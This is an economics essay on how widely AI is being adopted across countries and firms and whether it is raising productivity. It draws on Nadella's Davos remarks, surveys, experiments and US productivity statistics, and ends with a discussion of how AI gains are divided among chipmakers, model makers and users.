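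Microsoft's first-quarter report also gives figures for three of the conditions on Nadella's list.

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI use | 27.5% | 15.4% |

A simple calculation suggests that limited internet access holds back AI use in the South more than a lack of basic digital skills, such as finding information online. In the South, 73% of people with internet access have these skills, and AI users equal 32% of the people who have them. If the South had the North's internet access and these two rates stayed the same, its AI use would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing almost half the gap. If its internet users instead became as skilled as the North's, AI use would rise by only about one percentage point. The skills Nadella had in mind,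 such as learning when to trust an AI tool at work, are more advanced and may explain part of the remaining gap.

The calculation assumes that newly connected people would behave like those already online. Misra and colleagues make a similar argument from the 15 countries with the least internet access for which they had usable data. On average, only 9% of people there used AI, but among those with internet access the share was 23%, slightly more than the 20% in other countries. They conclude that the main barrier is access rather than demand. That is probably right, but people who are online in a poorly connected country tend to be richer and better educated than those who are not. The method can also be badly wrong for the least-connected countries. It implies that 55% of internet users in Burundi use AI, more than in Norway, because Microsoft had too little data on Burundi and used an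 average for East Africa instead.

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI. Cheaper tokens won't help them much until they have electricity and an internet connection.

Among people who are already connected, language and price seem to make a large difference. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% to 40.6% in about a year. The country's grid and networks were excellent throughout, but the models became better at Korean. On questions from the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 100. Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. All three came within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

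Price mattered more in poorer countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offered its chatbot free and didn't ask for a credit card, and Microsoft estimates that Africans use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Misra and colleagues found that China's share of AI users rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. This is the kind of diffusion Nadella wants, but when people in Nigeria use a free Chinese chatbot, they don't help pay for American data centres.

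The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries concentrate on "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages. The farmer in Nadella's example used a tool of this kind. The World Bank lists more obstacles to AI use than Nadella does, including weak management and weak institutions, which a large cloud company can't fix by investing.

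Leading in AI technology doesn't guarantee wide use either. The United States builds most of the best models and much of the infrastructure, but it ranked only 24th in AI use in Microsoft's ranking of countries at the end of 2025 and 21st in the first half of 2026. The title of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is slightly harsh, since the share of Americans using AI was still rising.

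### Why business surveys disagree

To avoid being a bubble in Nadella's sense, AI must also spread to firms outside technology. In surveys from 2024 and 2025, the share of firms using AI ranged from about 10% to 78%, and much of the difference comes from how the question was worded.

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. A restaurant that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from around 10% to more than 17%, although firms could hardly have changed that much in a few weeks.

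Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with ten or more employees whether they use any of the AI technologies on a list. The consultancy McKinsey asks managers around the world, many of them at large companies, whether their organisation uses AI in at least one function. Misra and colleagues quote McKinsey's result.

| Survey | What counts as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, August 2025 | Use in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | 9.7% |
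| US Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | more than 17% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Use of at least one listed technology | 20% |
| McKinsey, 2024 | Use in at least one business function | 78% |

These figures are all correct, but the McKinsey figure is weak evidence about a typical firm, and the Census Bureau's older question left out much of the office work that people do with chatbots.

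The surveys' results are more consistent on which industries use AI. In response to the Census Bureau's older question, about a quarter of American firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, reported using AI in mid-2025, roughly ten times the rate among hotels and restaurants. Eurostat also found the highest use among information and communication firms, at over 60%. Use also varied widely between European countries, from 42% of firms in Denmark to about 5% in Romania, so the divide is not only between the Global North and South.

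According to Digital Watch, Nadella said that American companies were adopting AI more aggressively than companies elsewhere. This can be true even though the United States ranks 21st for individual use, because a few companies can adopt AI eagerly in a country where many people never use a chatbot.

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies what people do with Claude instead of asking them. In September 2025 it compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and India used it about a quarter as much as its population would predict, so use per working-age person was 17 times as high in Singapore. In Microsoft's figures for the same year, the share of people who used AI was only four times as high in Singapore as in India. Claude's popularity with programmers and relatively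 high price exaggerate the contrast, but the amount of AI people use is probably much more unequal between countries than the share of people who use it.

A new edition of the index came out five days before Nadella's session with Fink. It again linked use to national income and also examined users' education, so it may be the report that Fink mentioned on stage but didn't name.

### Small firms, new firms and large ones

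Fink asked Nadella whether AI was still mostly for large companies. Nadella called the pattern "a barbell", heavy at both ends. New small companies build everything around AI from the start. Large ones have the customers, data and know-how, but must change how thousands of people already work. If they are too slow, he said, they will "get schooled by someone small".

A survey of firms can make large ones look far ahead in AI use even when their employees are no more likely to use it, so Eurostat's figures may not contradict Nadella as they first appear to. In 2025, 17% of European firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 30% of medium-sized firms and 55% of those with 250 or more. But a large firm has more teams, and it counts as a user if only one of them uses AI. Suppose that every team of ten people has a 10% chance of using AI, whatever kind of firm it works in. A firm with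 one team then has a 10% chance of counting as a user, while a firm with ten teams has a 65% chance, because the chance that none of its teams uses AI is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

Nadella was also talking about new firms, and most small firms are not new. A plumbing business with twelve employees, for example, may be thirty years old and have little use for a chatbot. An earlier Census Bureau survey of 850,000 American firms in 2018 did collect information about young firms. Fewer than 6% of all firms used AI, but most very large ones did. Among young firms, use was more common in those that had venture capital, ambitious plans for growth or recent innovations. This pattern fits the barbell quite well, but the survey predates ChatGPT, and firms of that kind are the first to try most new technologies.

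None of these surveys measures how deeply a firm uses AI, which is what Nadella's claim is about. Ramp found that 1% of its business customers account for 80% of those customers' total spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that deep use is still rare at firms of any size.

### Trying AI, using it and working differently

Surveys often use "adoption" for three different things: trying AI once, using it regularly, and changing how work gets done because of it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measured use in the United States in late 2024 and found that nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. But only 23% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all working hours, far less than the 40% adoption figure might suggest. These figures are two years old, and all of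 them have surely risen.

Copilot shows a similar gap between access and use. Microsoft had more than 450 million paid business subscriptions to its office software in January 2026. By the summer it counted 30 million Copilot subscriptions, equal to between 6% and 7% of that total. In early July, *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) put the share below 4.5%, which matches the previous count of 20 million, and reported that far fewer customers returned to it every week. Subscriptions grew quickly, by half in three months, but more than nine in ten of the office workers Microsoft could most easily reach still did not have the paid version. Some of them use a free version or a competitor's product.

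Regular paid use brings the hyperscalers revenue for as long as customers think it worth the money, but Nadella's "local surplus" also requires customers to change how they work. In his example, his staff used to prepare notes for his roughly 50 meetings at Davos and pass them up through headquarters, much as they had when he joined Microsoft in 1992. Now he asks Copilot for a briefing and shares it with colleagues in every department. If the staff keep writing their notes, Microsoft pays for both the notes and Copilot. It gains when they stop writing them and do something more useful.

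Microsoft's survey of people who use AI at work offers some evidence of this kind of change. According to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 58% of them said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, but only 26% thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy. The survey covered only AI users, so in a country where a third of workers use AI, the 58% would be about 19% of all workers. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) presents the main problem as whether organisations are set up to benefit from what their employees can now do, which is close to what Nadella told Fink about "hard work". Microsoft sells AI to organisations, so this conclusion also suits its commercial interests.

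The clearest change so far is in programming. Microsoft's first-quarter report shows that developers uploaded code to GitHub, its code-sharing site, 78% more often than a year earlier. The number of completed code changes involving AI agents rose 28-fold in ten months. Some of this growth reflects AI spreading to other industries, since banks and carmakers also employ programmers. But much of it comes from the technology industry using its own product, which is weak evidence that the benefits are reaching other industries, as Nadella's test requires.

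### Compared with the PC and the internet

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes AI as "the fastest-spreading technology in human history", with more than 1.2 billion users in under three years. That number looks too high next to Microsoft's own estimate that 15.1% of working-age people, or about 800 million, used AI in the first half of 2025. The total would reach 1.2 billion only if 15% of the whole world population, including children, had used it.

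Even so, AI reached 800 million people less than three years after the launch of ChatGPT, while the internet took around fifteen years from the opening of the web to reach a similar share of the world's population. AI spread faster only because those people were already online.

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how quickly Americans took up generative AI, the PC and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Generative AI spread faster than the other two overall, but the difference came from use at home. At work, it spread only about as fast as the PC, and to much the same people, with educated workers well ahead. A firm that wanted PCs in 1984 had to buy a machine for every desk, whereas its employees today can open a chatbot on the computers they already have. Because AI costs so little to try, its speed at work is a little less impressive than the comparison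 suggests.

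## How AI use becomes higher productivity

When an employee uses AI to finish a task in half the time, the employer becomes more productive only if it then produces more, produces something better or spends less.

### From a faster task to more output

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing letters to customers. An AI tool that drafts the letters cuts this to five hours, saving 12.5% of the week. But the handler has to spend two hours reading every draft and correcting some, so the net saving is three hours, or 7.5%.

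Those three hours raise the company's productivity only if it settles more claims with the same staff, settles the same number with fewer staff, or gives the handler something else useful to do. If every claim also needs a visit from a surveyor, and the surveyors are fully booked, the company will settle no more claims than before. If managers still want a weekly report that nobody reads, the handler may spend the extra time on it. The handler may also take a longer lunch, which benefits the handler but doesn't increase output.

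Even without these losses, the parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain. If AI speeds up a share s of a job by a factor of k, the job takes (1 − s) + s/k of its former time. Letters take a quarter of the handler's time, so doubling the speed of writing them cuts the total time to 87.5% of what it was. If AI wrote perfect letters instantly, the total would still be 75%, and the handler could do at most a third more work.

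Workers who save time with AI sometimes create extra work for their colleagues. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford researchers, 40% said that in the past month they had received AI-made work that looked finished but wasn't. They reported spending about two hours dealing with each case, so the employer may have lost time overall even though the sender saved some.

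### Nadella's recipe

Nadella told Fink that companies need the right mindset, the right skills and their own data. The mindset he described is one where leaders expect to change "the work—the workflow—with the technology", as Angelo quotes him. He compared this to the 1980s, when office computers created what he called a new class of "knowledge work". Employees have to learn to use AI, mostly by using it. Companies also have to give the AI access to what they know about their customers and past decisions, or its answers will be no better than a competitor's.

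For the insurer, the right mindset might mean abolishing the weekly report and letting AI settle simple claims from photographs, so that surveyors visit only the difficult ones. Handlers would need the skill to notice when the AI has misjudged a photograph, and the AI would need the company's records of past claims and payouts. These changes would remove the bottleneck of claims waiting for a surveyor, whereas writing letters faster only added more claims to the queue.

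Nadella thought the hardest part for a large company was its structure, because information "trickles up" through departments and AI "flattens the entire information flow". He said a company would be stuck without "a new production function". A production function is the relation between a company's inputs, such as labour and equipment, and its output. PwC's chairman, Mohamed Kande, made a similar point that week, telling Fortune that companies had forgotten the basics of adopting a technology.

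The recipe is sensible but hard to prove wrong, because if a company gains nothing from AI, anyone can say it did not change enough. Nadella's view that the results will come slowly has the same weakness, but researchers can test the economic theory behind it.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that companies have to retrain staff, redesign their processes and develop new products to benefit from a general-purpose technology. This work is an investment, but official statistics count little of it as one, so productivity at first looks worse than it is.

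Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth $100,000 a year. The company takes ten of them off their usual jobs for one year to redesign how everyone works.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the company | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods produced | $10 million | $9 million | $11 million |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |

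Measured productivity falls by 10% during the redesign, but if the new methods are worth $1 million, the workers have produced as much as before. Afterwards, measured productivity is too high. The company earns a return on its new methods, but statisticians never counted them as capital, so the official figures treat the whole return as a gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, like the letter J.

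Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity would have been 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 if official figures had included the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. Such a large correction for a mature technology suggests that official figures could leave out a good deal of what companies are now doing with AI.

But a technology that never pays off also starts with costs, so an early dip doesn't show that a rise will follow. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, offers better evidence, using Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, especially at older firms. Among factories that survived, those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster, but leaving out the failures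 makes the later gains look larger. The data also predate ChatGPT, and a factory that installs AI to inspect parts has to change more of its operations than an office that buys chatbot subscriptions.

### Adding up the tasks

Economists can also estimate the gain for a whole economy from the tasks AI affects:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of output × average cost saving on them

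If the affected tasks account for 10% of what an economy produces and AI makes them 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which is a good approximation when the savings are small.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, applied the formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started with an estimate that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9% of output. Based on a study of computer vision, he assumed that automation would be profitable for only 23% of these within ten years, which left 4.6% of output. Two experiments with early chatbots, one on writing and one on customer support, suggested an average labour saving of 27%. Labour is only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost saving was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gave a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years.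 Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the chatbots had been tested on tasks that are easy to learn, and his preferred figure was below 0.53%.

Better and cheaper models have made at least two of his inputs look too low. The 19.9% reflected what people expected of AI in 2023, before agents could do long tasks on their own. The 23% came from custom-built systems. Language models need much less tailoring, and the cost of a given level of performance has since fallen steeply. The 27% saving is less certain, because newer studies disagree. Labour's share of costs has probably changed little.

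Suppose that AI can affect 40% of output, that using it is profitable in 60% of those cases, and that it saves 40% of the labour. AI would then be used for 24% of output, where it would cut costs by about 21%, and the productivity gain would be about 5% over ten years. Because the inputs are multiplied together, this gain is nearly eight times Acemoglu's, even though each input is less than three times his.

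Other estimates differ from his by even more. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cite several of them. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani made one for Goldman Sachs in 2023, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made another in 2024, and Florian Misch and colleagues made a third in 2025. The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period.

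| Estimate | What rises | Gain, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity, United States | at most 0.07 |
| Misch and colleagues | Total factor productivity, Europe | 0.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | Total factor productivity | 0.07 to 1.24 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technological revolutions | Productivity | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Briggs and Kodnani | Labour productivity, United States | 1.5 |

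Even the highest figure would leave rich economies growing at under 4% a year, well short of the 10% that Nadella in 2025 called the real benchmark.

Anthropic made a newer estimate in November 2025 from 100,000 conversations with Claude. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and the average time saving was about 80%. This implied an extra 1.8 points of labour productivity growth a year if everyone used AI in this way. In January 2026 Anthropic allowed for the tasks Claude fails at and lowered the growth estimate to about 1.0 points. The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the answers, and people mostly bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so 80% is a poor guide to the average job.

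The formula adds up savings on tasks the economy already performs, so it leaves out the value of new products, such as a drug that would not otherwise have existed. Acemoglu's estimate could therefore be right about office work and still omit the benefit Nadella considers most important.

### What companies report

PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories in the autumn of 2025. Over the previous twelve months, 56% had seen no significant financial benefit from AI, 33% had seen either higher revenue or lower costs, and 12% had seen both. About 44% therefore reported some gain, though they did not have to say how large it was. That share is far higher than the 10% to 12% that Angelo gave.

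Yotzov and colleagues did ask about the size of AI's effect. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most took part in surveys run by their central banks, which verify who they are and don't pay them. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over three years. Counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, Yotzov and colleagues found an average gain of 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. This is much closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Goldman Sachs's.

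By simple division, the 11% of firms that noticed an effect gained about 2.6% on average. The true average could be somewhat different, because an executive whose company had gained a quarter of a percent would probably have answered "no impact", and a company that had doubled its productivity would count as a gain of only 7.5%.

The effect is small partly because the executives themselves used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week. If the same work would have taken two hours without it, AI saves half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week. If half of that time is wasted, the gain is about 0.6%. American employees reported using AI for only slightly longer.

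British firms in every industry reported some gain on average. The largest was 0.8% in information and communications, the sector that includes technology companies, followed by 0.5% in professional and scientific firms. By Nadella's test this is mildly encouraging, since the gains have reached other industries, though not evenly.

The executives expected AI to do much more over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% on average and by 2.3% in the United States. They also expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so nearly half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Fink's question at Davos, whether surplus means fewer workers, therefore seems fair. These executives have forecast their own sales and hiring well, but that is weak evidence that they can forecast the effects of a technology most of them had not yet benefited from.

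Baslandze and colleagues measured the productivity gain from AI in two ways. They asked nearly 750 American executives, mostly finance chiefs, how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives the gain in revenue per worker, which averaged only 0.6%.

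The case of the handler who writes letters faster could explain the difference, because a finance chief may honestly report higher output per worker even though the company has no more revenue and no fewer staff. Baslandze and colleagues offer the more hopeful explanation that revenue takes time to follow. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are about the same size as the gains in revenue per worker those executives expected for 2026. But the 2026 figures were forecasts from the same people who gave the higher answer for 2025.

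Revenue can also overstate how much the economy gains from AI. In this survey, the companies with the largest gains were mostly those using AI to improve their products or reach more customers. If one insurer uses AI to win customers from another, its revenue per worker rises and its rival's falls, but the economy may gain nothing.

The two surveys differ on the size of the gain, although Baslandze and colleagues write that the findings broadly match. Even their lower figure, 0.6% in one year, is twice what Yotzov and colleagues found over three years. This may be partly because the smallest gain the finance chiefs could select was 1% to 5%, which counted as 3%. In both surveys, the typical firm reported no gain.

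People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an early 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but surveys of time saved still rely on people's own estimates.

### The report that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, newspapers widely reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a project at MIT. They reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

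The report's numbers don't support the headline. About 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for their particular business, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into use with a measurable effect on profit. The 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot. A quarter of those that ran one succeeded, which is not obviously bad for new business software.

To count as a success, a tool also had to show a clear financial effect within about six months, and the J-curve predicts that few would. The sample was small and not random. General chatbots did much better. About 40% of organisations had put them into use, and employees at around 90% of the companies were using personal AI accounts for work. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends tools that learn and remember as the remedy. The report is reasonable evidence that companies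 found it hard to profit from custom AI tools in early 2025, but the exact percentage means little.

### Experiments in offices and call centres

Randomised experiments can measure AI's effects without relying on people's opinions. One of the largest such experiments outside software tested Microsoft's own product. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues gave Copilot to randomly chosen employees among 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. After three months, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. Dillon and colleagues found no change in the amount or kind of work they did.

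Two hours is 5% of a normal week, so the saving was meaningful. Employees seem to have used most of it to work less in the evenings, which they presumably liked but which statisticians won't count as output. The result also fits what Nadella said about workflows, because one employee with Copilot can answer email faster but can't cancel a meeting that colleagues still expect to attend. An experiment that gave Copilot to whole departments and let them reorganise their work would test his advice better.

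In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. The task took a day, and judges rated the ideas on paper. Most of the cost of a new shampoo comes later, in testing, manufacturing and advertising, so the result doesn't show that one person with AI could do the work of two throughout product development.

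The best evidence of a gain that lasts beyond the task comes from recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A person interviewed some of them and an AI voice agent interviewed others, and human recruiters then made every hiring decision. Those interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. These outcomes matter to the employer, and AI took over the step that had needed the most staff time.

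Gains like these have not yet led to higher earnings for workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with official records. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their time, but by 2024 chatbots had had close to zero effect on earnings and hours.

### The American figures

American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace continues for a year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 0.9%. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3%.

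Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%. The third quarter of 2025 also outpaced the year as a whole. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* gives an annual rate of 4.9% for that quarter but a rise of only 1.9% over the year. A single good quarter is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity.

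A yearly rise of 2.1% is also close to the average since 1987, which is 2.0% according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The current rate is clearly better than the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019, but the recovery began before most people had heard of generative AI. The same release divides labour productivity growth into three parts.

| Contribution, in percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
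|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A more skilled or experienced workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 3.0 | 2.2 |

If companies have found better ways to work with AI, the gain should appear mainly in total factor productivity. But total factor productivity growth almost halved in 2025, as many more companies took up AI. This could be the dip in the J-curve, but it could just as well be normal variation, and the 2025 figures are preliminary.

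Industry figures show whether the gains extend beyond technology. Total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, with wholesale trade in the lead, according to Targeted News Service's summary of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release of 20 November 2026. In 2024 it had risen in 13 of 21, according to the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), but that list counted two branches of manufacturing separately as well as manufacturing as a whole. Without the two branches, the 2024 figure is 12 of 19, so the gains were less widespread in 2025.

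Wholesale trade, the leading industry, is not a technology industry, which is what Nadella would want, but AI is unlikely to explain its lead. Wholesalers are not among the heaviest users of AI, and they were recovering from a bad year. *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025) shows that their total factor productivity fell by 1.2% in 2024. It also shows that productivity growth matched AI use poorly that year. Retail gained 6.0%, while the information sector, where AI use was highest, gained 0.8% and finance lost 0.8%.

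### Why it is hard to credit AI

Anything that raises output faster than hours worked raises labour productivity. A restaurant that serves 10% more customers with the same waiters working the same hours has become more productive, even if it uses no AI. For *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Marketplace interviewed three economists about the year's strong productivity. They attributed it to strong spending, weak hiring and slow growth in hours worked, and the article doesn't quote any of them mentioning AI.

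The business cycle can also raise productivity temporarily. When companies lay people off, younger and less educated workers tend to go first, so the remaining workers are more productive on average. When demand recovers, companies often give their existing staff more work before they hire.

Investment in AI can raise labour productivity without helping technology companies' customers work better. A new data centre needs very few staff, so it increases the amount of capital per hour worked, and labour productivity rises as a result. This gain comes from the AI boom, but it is evidence only that technology companies have bought equipment.

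Even the count of hours is uncertain. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many employers include unauthorised immigrants when they report staff numbers to the Bureau, but leave them out of their unemployment-insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The Bureau later uses those records to correct its job figures. If the correction removes 1% of workers one year and 2% the next, while everyone goes on working, measured productivity rises by about 1% even though actual productivity hasn't changed. The institute still puts trend productivity growth in America at 2.5% a year, up from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019.

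Economists disagree about how much of the recent productivity growth to credit to AI. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the gains were becoming visible. He pointed out that the government had revised job numbers down while output stayed strong, and estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. The official figure, published a few weeks later, was 2.2%. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* is more cautious, reporting "early, tentative signals" in strong American growth and in some service industries. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued early in 2026 that AI was everywhere except in the economic data. He was adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers.

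The official figures can't settle the argument yet because AI's plausible effects are smaller than the changes in productivity growth that occur from year to year for other reasons. AI accounted for about a twentieth of the 2.2% productivity growth in 2025 if it added 0.1 points, as Yotzov and colleagues' survey suggests, or more than a quarter if it added 0.6 points, as Baslandze and colleagues' lower estimate suggests. American productivity also surged in the late 1990s, after Solow's remark, so weak evidence of a gain in 2026 is little reason to conclude that none will come.

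### The drug that AI helped to market

There is good evidence that AI can speed up a clinical trial, which is one part of Nadella's drug example. At an American hospital group, Ozan Unlu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool that reads medical records to find patients who qualify for a study of heart failure. They randomly assigned 4,476 patients to be screened by staff with the tool or by staff without it. Staff with the tool enrolled 35 patients, and staff without it enrolled 19.

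Finding patients is often one of the slowest parts of a trial, so doing it faster helps, but patients still have to take the drug for as long as before. If a trial needs one year to recruit patients and two years to treat and observe them, recruiting twice as fast shortens it from three years to two and a half. AI can also draft the long reports that regulators require, which saves weeks or months in a process that usually takes around ten years.

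Nadella's point about a successful drug is weaker. The nearest example is baricitinib, an arthritis drug made by Eli Lilly. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify it as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Trials later found that it reduced deaths, and American regulators approved it for that use in 2022. Patients and a drug company gained, much as Nadella described, but AI found a new use for an existing drug and did not speed up the trial.

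One of the most advanced drugs discovered by AI was rentosertib, intended to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in twelve weeks among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 among those on a placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show that the drug works. When Nadella spoke at Davos, no regulator had approved a new drug discovered by AI.

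In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, compared with two hours in the Copilot experiment. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

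Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten promising ideas a month and can test five. If AI doubles the number of ideas to twenty, the laboratory still tests five, and its backlog grows by fifteen a month instead of five. It may gain something by choosing the best five from a longer list, but it needs faster tests to gain much more. In drug development, the slowest test is the clinical trial.

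## Who keeps the money AI makes

Even if AI raises productivity, the companies that use it may keep little of the gain. Their AI suppliers may take some of it by raising prices, and competition may force the companies to pass much of the rest on to their customers.

### How a gain is divided

Suppose an insurer's AI system saves $10 million a year in staff time. Making the chips, generating the electricity and paying the engineers costs $1 million, leaving a surplus of $9 million. The insurer pays a model maker, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains and sells AI models. The model maker rents computing from a cloud provider for $2 million, and the cloud provider buys chips from a chipmaker.

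The price of the model depends on the insurer's best alternative. If an open-weight model could do the same work for $2.5 million a year, and switching to it would cost the equivalent of another $0.5 million a year, the model maker can charge up to $3 million a year before the insurer leaves. The limit rises to $7.5 million if switching would cost $5 million a year.

| Share of the yearly surplus | Switching is easy | Switching is hard |
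|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Cloud provider | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Model maker | $0.9 million | $5.4 million |
| Insurer, its staff and its customers | $7.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |

Switching models might be hard because staff have spent years correcting the model's mistakes and the model maker controls the record of those corrections. A new model would have to start without them. AI is equally productive in both columns, but the insurer's side gets almost three times as much if it can take the corrections to a new model.

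Chipmakers and cloud providers can gain from switching costs too. Programmers have written a great deal of software for Nvidia's chips, for example, so a customer who buys another brand may have to rewrite some of it.

The gain in the last row of the table still has to be divided. If rival insurers have equally good AI, they will cut premiums to win business, and most of the gain will go to policyholders. If rivals' AI is worse, the insurer can keep the gain as profit. Staff will get part of it if they are hard to replace. The $10 million saving used to be paid as wages. The economy gains if the workers no longer needed for claims do other useful work, but those workers can still lose if the new work pays less.

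### The sovereignty of a firm

At Davos, Fink asked Nadella whether people misunderstood data sovereignty, meaning control over where data is kept and who can use it. According to Digital Watch, Nadella replied that "the sovereignty of a firm" was the least discussed topic in AI and would be the most discussed by the end of the year. Much of a company's knowledge is tacit, meaning its staff learned it from experience and may never have written it down. Nadella said a company needs to be able to put this knowledge into the weights of a model it controls, or it has no sovereignty and its value leaks to a model company. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model produces.

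He compared this to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, in which countries gain from trade by specialising in what they do relatively well. He said firms also have comparative advantages and need to preserve them. When Fink asked whether one model would dominate, Nadella predicted "a multi-model world", in which a firm combines other companies' models, feeds them its own data and uses them to build its own model.

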